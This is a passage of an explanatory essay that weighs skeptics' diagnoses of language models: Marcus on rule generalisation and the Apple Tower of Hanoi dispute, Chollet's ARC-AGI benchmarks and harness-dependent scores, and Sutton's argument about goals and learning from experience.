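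The result holds for multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks of the time, if they represent each variable with several binary nodes and their training algorithm adjusts each connection using only information available at that connection. It does not hold for a network that represents the whole number with a single node. With a linear output, such a network learns to copy from a few examples and then copies any number, but it can learn only straight-line rules of the form $f(x) = mx + b$, so it can't learn arbitrary pairings like the names and numbers in a phone book. The right weights would make the network with several nodes per variable copy perfectly, but training on this data doesn't find them. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) makes the related point that an algorithm's ability to judge whether two unfamiliar letters are identical can depend on how the letters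 are encoded and how the training works.

Marcus's derivation does not apply to language models because they don't meet these conditions. They use the transformer, a later architecture that applies the same weights at every position in a text. A transformer can therefore use what it learns about copying a 1 at the start of a number to copy a 1 at the end. Marcus can still argue that language models have a similar weakness, but he needs experiments on them to show it.

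### Seven-month-olds and new syllables

The copying example counts against networks as models of the mind only if people generalise more freely. In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues published experiments in *Science* that tested this in seven-month-old infants. Each infant listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" with a fixed pattern, either ABA, as in "ga na ga" and "li ti li", or ABB. The researchers then played sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and measured how long the infants looked at a flashing light beside the loudspeaker. In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants looked longer when the pattern differed from the one they had heard.

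An infant could pass this test just by noticing whether a syllable occurs twice in a row, which happens in ABB but not in ABA. The researchers therefore compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, and infants still told them apart. The infants might have relied on the last two syllables alone, but Marcus reports pilot data in which infants also distinguished AAB from BAB, which end the same way.

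The dispute was mainly about what the looking times meant. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman replied that infants come to the laboratory with seven months of experience, whereas Marcus's networks had started from nothing. They first trained a network to tell whether two syllables were the same, and it then handled the patterns with new syllables. Marcus answered that the training signal supplied the rule for "same" and "different" from outside, so the network still relied on a rule.

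The infants did extend a pattern to syllables they had not heard in training, which the copying network failed to do. But noticing that two sounds match is a narrow skill, and an infant might have it without a general ability to manipulate variables. Marcus himself describes a case where adults generalise much as his networks do. Experimenters secretly altered the feedback people received when pointing at one or two spots on a screen. People learned to correct their pointing at those spots, but they applied the correction less and less the further away they pointed.

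### Lake and Baroni's transformer

The strongest experimental answer to this criticism is Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). It takes up a 1988 challenge from the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that neural networks lack systematicity. Someone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean can carry out "jump twice" on first hearing it, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought only a system with symbolic structure would do this reliably.

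Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer on a long stream of small tasks. Each task had its own miniature language, in which invented words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them, such as repeating a circle three times. Because the meanings changed from task to task, the network had to work them out from a few examples in its input, rather than memorise them, and then combine the words in new ways. On a test of this kind, people answered correctly about 81% of the time and the network about 82%, and the network made some of the same kinds of mistake.

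This is good evidence against the claim that a network needs built-in symbols to generalise systematically, since nobody had put rules or variables into the transformer. Marcus could reply that the training had made combining words in new ways a familiar task. The same method also failed completely on standard tests where the answers had to be longer than any in training, or where the sentences had new and more complex structures. A person who understands a rule can usually apply it to a longer case, at least when given enough time and something to write on. Since 2023 the dispute has moved to large commercial models, and it has been most heated over long cases.

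### The Apple puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models that produce long intermediate working before they answer. They chose four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two groups of pieces along a line. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

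The models had to write out every move, and one illegal move counted as failure. Each model made 25 attempts at each size.

| Puzzle | Moves needed | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, $n$ disks | $2^n - 1$ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly perfect with 5 disks and close to zero with 8; DeepSeek-R1 at 18% with 8 and close to zero with 9 |
| Checker Jumping, $n$ pieces a side | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | Collapse at about 4 a side (24 moves) |
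| River Crossing, $n$ pairs | 11 for 3 pairs | Collapse at about 3 pairs |
| Blocks World, $n$ blocks | Roughly proportional to $n$ | DeepSeek-R1 at 44% with 4 blocks, close to zero with 30 |

Two other findings are more interesting than the collapse itself. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model produced less reasoning, even though it had plenty of tokens left. And when the researchers put a solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, the model still failed at about the same size. They found the same for Checker Jumping, but the procedure they supplied there was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had most of the work to do.

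Marcus took the paper as confirmation of what he had been saying since 1998. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he points out that Claude solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and that a program any first-year student could write solves them all. But the Tower of Hanoi is an odd example of a problem outside the training data, since, as Marcus says himself, programs that solve it are freely available on the web. The failure with the supplied procedure suggests instead that a model can have a rule available and still not carry it out accurately for long. Shojaee and colleagues partly explain the River Crossing results by the training data, because they suspect that examples with many pairs are rare on the web. Nobody outside the companies can check that without access to the training data.

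### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen ran the experiments and says that Claude did most of the writing. He objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people. The models had therefore received a zero on puzzles that can't be solved. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases. They answer that their models were already failing with three pairs, which can be solved.

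Lawsen's other main objection was that full solutions to the larger puzzles were too long for the models to write out. At ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit runs out at 12 or 13 disks. He concedes that the models failed well before that, but argues that they cut their answers short on purpose, and cites an output in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but not those where a model writes an illegal move early in its answer. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came after about 40.

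Compounding errors, as in LeCun's formula, do not seem to fully explain the failures. If a model solves 80% of seven-disk puzzles and its error rate per move stays the same, it should solve about 64% of eight-disk puzzles, which take twice as many moves. Claude solved almost none, so its error rate per move rose with the size of the puzzle.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although he admits he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows the models can state the rule. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

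In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismisses Lawsen's paper as an error-ridden joke. It did contain errors, some of which Lawsen has corrected, but its point about the impossible puzzles was right. Marcus responds more carefully to the objection that many people also fail with eight disks. He grants that they do, and says that this is why people invented computers. People often fail because they run out of memory, which doesn't excuse a machine with gigabytes of it, and he wants a general AI to combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable goal, but he is then demanding that the models do better than people, when the question was whether they reason as people do. A system could fail to meet his demand and still be as intelligent as a person.

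### The replication and the review of 2026

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the last position reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks on. They usually followed the rules but moved disks back and forth in an endless loop.

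The River Crossing results were very different. Once the researchers left out the impossible cases, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take nearly 200 crossings. The hardest cases were much smaller, with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four makes the puzzle easier because one pair can ferry the other pairs across one by one, keeping every actor with the right agent. With a boat for three, there are few safe moves, and the player has to search for them. Gemini also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the version the Apple researchers had relied on in their defence.

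This replication is the best evidence in the dispute, and it supports only part of Marcus's claim. A language model can apply a simple rule correctly for far longer than the original paper suggested. But it still failed on the Tower of Hanoi, where it had to keep track of a changing arrangement of disks, even when length could not explain the failure. The exact point of failure is uncertain because there were only ten attempts at each size. Both papers tested models from the first half of 2025, so their results don't show where a model from late 2026 would fail.

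Marcus has cited further work as vindication. In 2025 he pointed to LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems designed to keep solutions out of the training data. The models of the time scored zero on its hardest problems. In a February 2026 post, he welcomed a review called *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* as further proof that the reasoning of language models is "deeply flawed". Part of the post appears in a forum thread started by highplainsdem (2026), *A very pro-AI account on both Bluesky and X*. According to a summary quoted there, the review distinguishes failures built into current architectures, failures in particular applications, and cases where a small change of wording reverses the answer. Such a review shows that language models fail in many ways, but it can't show how often, because it collects failures, and it necessarily covers models older than the review.

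Marcus concedes in *Five quick updates* that networks cope with unfamiliar data somewhat better than they did in 1998, but he still regards handling such data as their central problem.

### The four steps

In *The Next Decade in AI*, published before ChatGPT existed, Marcus (2020) proposes four steps towards what he calls robust AI, meaning systems that apply what they know as reliably and flexibly as an ordinary adult. When he prompted GPT-2, then the best-known language model, with six frogs on a log, two leaving and three joining, it gave the number of frogs as seventeen. A problem like this is no longer much of a test, but it is useful for showing what each step would add.

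The first step is a hybrid architecture, which combines a neural network with operations over variables. The network would interpret the sentence, and the symbolic part would compute $6 - 2 + 3$ by a procedure that works for any numbers, including ones it has never encountered. Marcus proposed a similar hybrid for children's grammar in the early 1990s, with a rule that adds "-ed" to regular verbs and a network that remembers the irregular ones. He also counts Google Search and AlphaGo as hybrids. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players by combining neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves.

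The second step is large-scale knowledge, some of it abstract and causal. In the frog problem, this includes the fact that an animal that leaves a log is no longer on it. Marcus's own example is that if someone breaks a bottle of liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the drink or the size of the bottle. A language model picks up such regularities from text, but they are spread across its weights, where nobody can easily inspect or correct them. People could inspect and correct explicit statements. Marcus and Sutton disagree about how much of this knowledge people should write in by hand.

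Reasoning, the third step, means deriving conclusions that nobody has stated. A system that knows that broken bottles leak, and that a full one has just smashed above a laptop, should infer that the laptop is in danger. Language models often produce such conclusions. An explicit reasoning procedure would guarantee that each conclusion follows from what the system knows, although a conclusion could still be false if that knowledge was wrong.

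The last step, cognitive models, gives the other three something to work on. A cognitive model is a running record of the things in a situation, their properties and their relations. Marcus compares it to the software in a video game, which keeps track of where each character is and what it is carrying, and updates this after every move. For the frogs, the record would include a count that goes from six to four to seven. Marcus also asked GPT-2 where his clothes were, given that he had left them at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up. It answered that they were at his mother's house, which is a plausible kind of place for clothes, but it had not kept track of these particular clothes as a cognitive model would.

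Marcus says the hybrid architecture is necessary but not sufficient. He wants to keep neural networks because operations over variables do not explain learning, but he told Hoffmann that combining the networks with classical AI would take the field only part of the way.

Developers have since taken part of his advice in a form he did not describe. A language model that writes a program and has its harness run it uses variables in his sense. A program for the Tower of Hanoi, for example, works for any number of disks because that number is a variable. Marcus acknowledges in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that models can make up for their weaknesses with code, but he doesn't consider even this reliable. The model still has to recognise that a problem calls for a program and translate the problem into one correctly, and it does both with the neural network whose reliability he doubts. Developers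 have made less progress on the cognitive models he recommends. A chatbot's record of a situation is usually the text in its context, and when a later sentence changes the situation, no separate component updates the record or checks that it is still consistent.

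## Abstraction and efficient learning: Chollet's diagnosis

Marcus focuses on whether a system can apply a rule reliably, but François Chollet is more interested in how the system finds the rule and how much practice it needs first. He thinks language models have an enormous number of skills but are poor at working out a new one from a few examples. Unlike the other three skeptics, he turned his diagnosis into a public test, so it can be compared with scores going back to 2020. By September 2026, a system built on a language model had scored 99.9% on the newest version of the test.

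### Why skill is poor evidence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent. One way is to build in knowledge. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with methods that engineers had written for chess, and neither the program nor what the engineers learned from it was much use beyond similar board games.

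The other way is to add data. Chollet describes a program with a table that stores a good move for each of a vast number of video game situations. In a new situation, the program plays the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game, but its ability to generalise would be minimal and would never improve.

In people, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using general abilities that could also be used to learn other things. A machine may have the same skill without those abilities. When an engineer writes a program that solves a puzzle, Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineer and regards the program as a product of that intelligence. He accepts skill as the right measure when people only want the system to perform that task.

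### The definition

In simplified form, Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency is

$$\text{intelligence} = \operatorname*{average}_{\text{tasks}} \left[ \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} \right].$$

The full formula also multiplies each term by the skill reached and the value of the task, and averages over the courses training might take.

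All three quantities depend on the lengths of programs. Priors are the share of the shortest solution that the system already contains when it starts the task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. If a fast learner needs ten examples and a slow one needs a hundred from the same series, the formula counts ten towards the first learner's experience and all hundred towards the second's. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing after one combines the system's starting knowledge with the shortest program that handles the training examples.

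The paper illustrates that last quantity with an example of how the simplest rule that fits past data may leave out something the system will need later. A system sees two points on a number line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". A very short rule, that positive numbers are true, fits both points but fails on the next one, −0.1, which is also labeled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

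Now take two systems that reach equal skill at a task with generalisation difficulty $G$. Both start with 10 units of priors. The first needs 10 units of experience and the second needs 990:

$$\frac{G}{10+10} = \frac{G}{20}, \qquad \frac{G}{10+990} = \frac{G}{1000}.$$

The first system is fifty times as intelligent as the second on this task, even though both would score the same on a test of their final skill.

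Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Many people will also find it odd that knowledge counts against a system twice, by adding to its priors and by reducing the generalisation difficulty. A system that starts with the whole solution to a task scores zero on it, however useful the system is. *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue from 2024, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet wanted a definition that would guide research, and doesn't claim that his is the only correct one. It works best as a definition of the ability to learn.

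### Similarity and structure

Chollet argues that language models learn inefficiently because they are good at only one of two kinds of abstraction. He distinguishes the two in the slides of a talk, *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI* (2023).

The first kind measures similarity on a continuous scale. To decide whether a picture shows a face, a system can measure how close the picture is to typical faces it has stored. A change in lighting alters that distance only slightly, so the answer stays the same.

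The second kind depends on exact program structure. A function that sorts a list works equally well on prices and ages, because its steps are the same for any numbers. Such a function uses variables in Marcus's sense. An approximately correct result is not enough, because a list with one number out of place is not sorted.

Chollet calls the transformer a great machine for the first kind. A language model represents tokens as positions in a continuous space, so it can blend patterns it has learned, for instance to rewrite a letter in the style of Shakespeare. In a 2023 remark that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Chollet compares a model to a database of millions of small programs and a prompt to a search query. The model can retrieve a program or a blend of several, but it doesn't write a new one for a new problem. A blend is often good enough for style but not for arithmetic,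 and Chollet's slides list GPT-4's accuracy at multiplying three-digit numbers as 59%.

He also offered a stronger hypothesis, that a language model's performance depends only on how familiar a task is, not on how complex it is. The Apple results count against the claim about complexity, since the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a familiar puzzle, once there were enough disks.

### A grid task, step by step

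Chollet's 2019 test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1), contains 1,000 different puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids on average. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, apply it to a new grid, and get every cell right. The puzzles require no prior knowledge beyond basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry.

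Here is a small puzzle of this type, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell. The three example pairs are:

$$
\begin{bmatrix}2&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\to\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\2&0&0\end{bmatrix}
\qquad
\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&4&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\to\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&4&0\end{bmatrix}
\qquad
\begin{bmatrix}0&0&3\\0&0&0\\0&0&5\end{bmatrix}\to\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&3\\0&0&5\end{bmatrix}
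$$

Several rules explain the first pair, but only one explains all three.

| Candidate rule | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the grid upside down | fits | fails | fails |
| Move every coloured cell down two rows | fits | fails | fails |
| Move every coloured cell to the bottom row | fits | fits | fails |
| Let coloured cells fall until the floor or another cell stops them | fits | fits | fits |

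The third rule fails on the last pair because the 3 and the 5 would land in the same place. The test grid and its answer under the fourth rule are:

$$
\begin{bmatrix}6&0&7\\0&8&0\\9&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}\to\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\6&0&7\\9&8&1\end{bmatrix}
$$

The test grid has an extra row and five colours that don't occur in the examples, so it doesn't closely resemble any of them. The rule still applies because it is a short program that keeps the coloured cells in each column in order and puts all the empty ones above them.

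### Guided program synthesis

Program synthesis automates this procedure. A computer assembles candidate programs from a set of basic operations, runs each one on the examples, and discards those that give a wrong output. The difficulty is the number of candidates. The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, tried combinations of up to four operations from a set of 142. There are about 400 million sequences of four such operations and more than $10^{17}$ of eight.

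Chollet's remedy is to have a neural network guide the search. In the puzzle above, each output contains exactly the same colours as its input, so a network with experience of similar puzzles could suggest trying movements before changes of colour or size. If it left five plausible operations at each step, there would be only 390,625 eight-step sequences. The network uses similarity to guess where to look, and the computer checks each candidate program exactly against the examples, so a bad guess slows the search but doesn't lead it to accept a program that contradicts them.

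In a later talk that The Decoder reported, Chollet added a growing library to his proposal. The system would save useful pieces of the programs it finds and reuse them in later solutions, as a programmer does.

The method also has limits. A program can fit every example and still follow the wrong rule, as with the number line. The basic operations must be able to express the solution, and someone has to provide them or find a way for the system to learn them. Many real tasks also lack examples that a computer can check exactly.

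Chollet's company Ndea set out to develop this approach. At its launch, he gave it "a small but real chance" of producing AI that learns at least as efficiently as people, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns*. Ndea has published that plan, but no research results from the company seem to be widely known. OpenAI holds the record scores on ARC-AGI-3.

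### From o3 to the end of ARC-AGI-2

For its first five years, the benchmark supported Chollet's diagnosis. His 2023 slides reported scores of 5 to 10% for the best language models and more than 80% for people. In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet still argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning was not enough.

Two months later OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. With about 170 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%.

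ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning, so a task took people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The released version of o3 scored about 3%. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 was above 90% on both tests by mid-2026.

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers achieved part of this improvement through training data, whether they meant to or not. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a model generates new puzzles of the same type and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developers train the model on the successful reasoning. They can repeat this for millions of puzzles, until few test puzzles are really new to the model.

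The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In its reasoning, the model matched numbers to colours exactly as the ARC files do, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or the colours. This shows that ARC material was in the training data, as expected, since the public puzzles have been on the web since 2019. It doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of imitations, or how much lower the model's score would otherwise have been.

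### ARC-AGI-3

In 2019 Chollet acknowledged a weakness of his test: test-takers couldn't experiment. He suggested letting them ask for new examples and scoring them by how much feedback they needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, applies a similar idea in 135 small games.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover even what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. It published 25 games as demonstrations and held back the other 110, which are harder and deliberately different from the published ones. It uses 55 to test commercial models and 55 for its competition.

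The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2,$$

with an upper limit so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them.

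| Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch, March 2026) | standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | standard | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | provider's | 99.9% |

The lowest scores are sensitive to the foundation's choice of human baseline. It first used the second-best of the ten players, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The revised paper uses a baseline nearer the middle of the group and gives a score of 0.50%. Changes of this size can't explain the rise to 62.7%. At the end of October, EconoTimes (2026) still reported the September figures for Astra.

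### The two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that Astra's two scores come from the same model in different harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model wrote for itself between moves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

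OpenAI had pressed for these features before Astra came out. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol, with retained reasoning and condensed conversations, solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the fair comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7% with 7.8%. Many reports instead used 99.9% for Astra, a score from a different harness than Sol's. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the standard harness.

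The higher score is still legitimate. The Provider Adapter lets the model keep its train of thought, as human players do, and nothing in its description suggests that it contains strategies for the games. A person who forgot everything after each move except a page of notes would also play worse. This explanation fits an odd result in the standard harness, where Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and only 17.5% with low effort. Perhaps a model without hidden reasoning puts more of its working into the notes it keeps. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should manage with notes alone, and it now reports both scores.

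With OpenAI's harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. The foundation recruited about 500 people as players, without regard to their skill at puzzles.

However, the Astra run cost far more than the human players did. It cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's definition leaves out the cost of computation, though he mentions in his 2019 paper that a different version could include it.

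### How Chollet revised his view

In 2019 Chollet compared deep-learning systems to the table of stored moves, but he allowed that later methods might generalise better. In 2023 he left open whether language models got even 5 to 10% of the ARC puzzles right through crude reasoning, which developers might be able to scale up, or through memory, in which case developers would have to go on correcting one failure after another.

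The o3 result changed Chollet's mind about models that reason before they answer. In December 2024 he called it a genuine breakthrough and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, though he did not consider it AGI. The paper *ARC-AGI-3*, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, credits such models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems their training didn't prepare them for. It says that language models without this reasoning still do poorly even on ARC-AGI-1.

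The paper also changes the diagnosis. It argues that reasoning models can automate a field if their training covers the necessary knowledge and some procedure can check answers exactly, and that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way. In 2023, Chollet's diagnosis was that models couldn't put together new solutions at all. By 2026, his foundation accepted that they could, but disputed how broadly. The newer claim is harder to test because outsiders rarely know what a model's training covered.

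When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in its scores would represent real progress towards AGI, as Semafor reported. That improvement came within six months. In a post on Astra that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call the model AGI. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, went further in a statement for OpenAI's announcement, describing a step change in how efficiently the model learns.

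The foundation also reports in the post that once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation admits it was wrong to expect that an AI might solve the games but need many more actions than people.

### Does a saturated test refute the diagnosis?

Chollet's claim about plain language models holds, since they still fail even his first test. Astra's 96.7% without reasoning effort doesn't refute it, because Astra has had a great deal of training beyond predicting text and, even at that setting, can work things out in its replies over many moves.

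By the standard his foundation set, Chollet's diagnosis does not hold for the best systems of late 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* defines beating the test as matching human action efficiency on private games the AI has never seen. Astra did this on the 55 games for commercial models, at least with OpenAI's harness.

Chollet could reply that developers have supplied what he said was missing. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to record the game's state and plan its moves. In a separate experiment that let Astra run code, it wrote maze solvers and checked their predictions against what happened. This looks a lot like a neural network guiding a search for programs.

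*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It describes a harness built around the idea, in which the language model writes a program that predicts what each action in a game will do. The harness replays every earlier move through the program and reports wrong predictions so the model can correct the program. The model can then search for a plan inside the program without using any moves in the game. The harness carries out the plan one step at a time and stops as soon as the game differs from the prediction.

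On the 25 public games, Schema raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness to 99.2%. The level of these scores means little, because the public games are easier and the foundation has shown that a harness can get 100% on them by replaying human moves. The comparisons between versions of Schema are more informative. On the ten hardest games, with the older Claude Opus 4.8, they gave these results:

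| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Descriptions in ordinary prose instead of programs | 58.8% |
| No check against earlier moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| No check after each step | 52.4% |

Programs clearly helped. In one level, the version with programs needed 279 actions, while the prose version needed 1,219. But the prose version still reached 58.8%, and removing the check after each step lowered performance more than removing the programs did. Zeng and colleagues' results therefore support Chollet's remedy as a good way to use a language model, but don't show that it is the only way. His defenders also shouldn't count every success as hidden program synthesis, because then no result could count against him.

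The other possible reply is that the test was too narrow, which is plainly true of the earlier versions. In 2019 Chollet expected that a system with human-level results on ARC could do nearly the same range of tasks as people, though he called this speculative and compared it with the old hope that chess programs would reveal how people think. GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2, but then 7.8% on games that untrained people can play. OpenAI's two settings tripled that score, but it was still far below the human level.

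ARC-AGI-3 may be narrow as well. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. Astra was also released five months after the test, which gave developers time to train on similar games. Zeng and colleagues observe that models whose training data ended before the test's release score at most 30% in the official setup. This is weak evidence of special preparation, since newer models are better at most things, but nobody outside OpenAI can rule out such preparation.

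The action count also covers only part of Chollet's definition. The foundation's report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. But the number of actions measures experience within a game, while any relevant knowledge a model gained in training counts as priors. Human players bring priors too, including years of handling objects and often of playing games. Nobody has measured the priors of either the models or the humans. In the earlier example, the system that needed only 10 units of experience was fifty times as intelligent as the other because both had started with 10 units of priors. If it had started with 990, the two would have been equally intelligent.

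## Goals and learning from experience: Sutton's diagnosis

Chollet's formula accounts for how much experience a system needs to learn a skill. Richard Sutton cares more about whether the system keeps learning once people start using it. He thinks an intelligent system pursues a goal and learns from what happens as it does so, and that a language model does neither. In September 2025 he defended this view against the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks developers can add learning from experience to language models. The transcript, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, contains Sutton's argument and the main objections to it.

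### The argument in the interview

Sutton made his case in pieces over an hour. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Without a goal, no action is better than any other.
2. Knowledge has to be testable against what actually happens.
3. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what the world will do in response to its actions.
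4. In normal use, nothing tells the model whether it said the right thing, and it does not change when something surprises it.
5. A language model is therefore the wrong place to start building an intelligent system.

The first premise is Sutton's definition of intelligence, which he takes from the computer scientist John McCarthy. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, objects that the goals need not be the system's own, since an intelligent servant works towards someone else's. Sutton can accept this, because he says the reward can be anything, such as winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. So it doesn't matter to his argument who chooses a model's goals, as long as it has some.

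The second premise is about how a system could find out that it is wrong. Someone who believes the bus leaves at nine can check by going to the stop. Sutton calls this kind of check ground truth. He thinks a system without it can't even have prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth.

### Predicting text as a goal

Patel answered that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a real goal, because predicting a token doesn't influence which token comes next. He is right about the first stage of training, because the text stays the same whatever the network predicts.

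About a week later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model earns a reward for predicting that token well. This comparison leaves out most of what makes reinforcement learning hard. A reinforcement learner finds out only how well its chosen action worked, so it must try other actions to learn whether they work better. Its choices also affect which situations it meets next. A network learning from text is shown the correct token after every prediction, and its predictions don't affect the text that follows.

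But Sutton goes too far when he says that language models have no ground truth. During training, the actual next token can show that a prediction was wrong. Sutton would say that this is only a fact about what somebody wrote, but people often write down what happened. If a web page shows a program followed by its output, the network can't reliably predict the output without working out what the computer did. The third premise correctly describes what the training rewards, but it doesn't establish what the network learns. During this training, the network does lack any experience of the consequences of its own actions.

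### Surprise and learning in context

Patel also pointed out that a model will predict what a user is likely to say next if the user asks. Sutton did not accept this as a real prediction, because the model will not change if the user then says something else.

Patel's counterexample was a model that starts on a mathematics problem, writes that its approach is wrong, and tries another. This doesn't quite answer Sutton, since nothing has happened outside the model. A programming agent is a better example. It writes code that should pass a test, reads an unexpected error message and writes different code in response, although its weights stay the same.

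This is learning by a definition that Sutton himself has published. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) says in a footnote that a reinforcement-learning algorithm may adapt by any means, including adapting in context to feedback from the environment. So Sutton was wrong to tell Patel that language models make no changes in response to what happens. His narrower complaint, which he repeated in 2026 on Sequoia's podcast, is that their weights never change in use. This is true of nearly all of them, so what the programming agent found out is lost unless the harness saves a note.

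### Mathematics and code

Sutton conceded the most when he and Patel discussed mathematics. Patel noted that models trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said they seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics is more like standard planning, because the system works out the consequences of rules it already has, whereas in the physical world it has to learn what the consequences are.

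Silver and Sutton had earlier written that the shift to learning from experience "may have already started", even for language models, and gave DeepMind's AlphaProof as an example. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by trial and error, with a program checking each step. Silver and Sutton also mentioned programming systems that run their code and observe the result.

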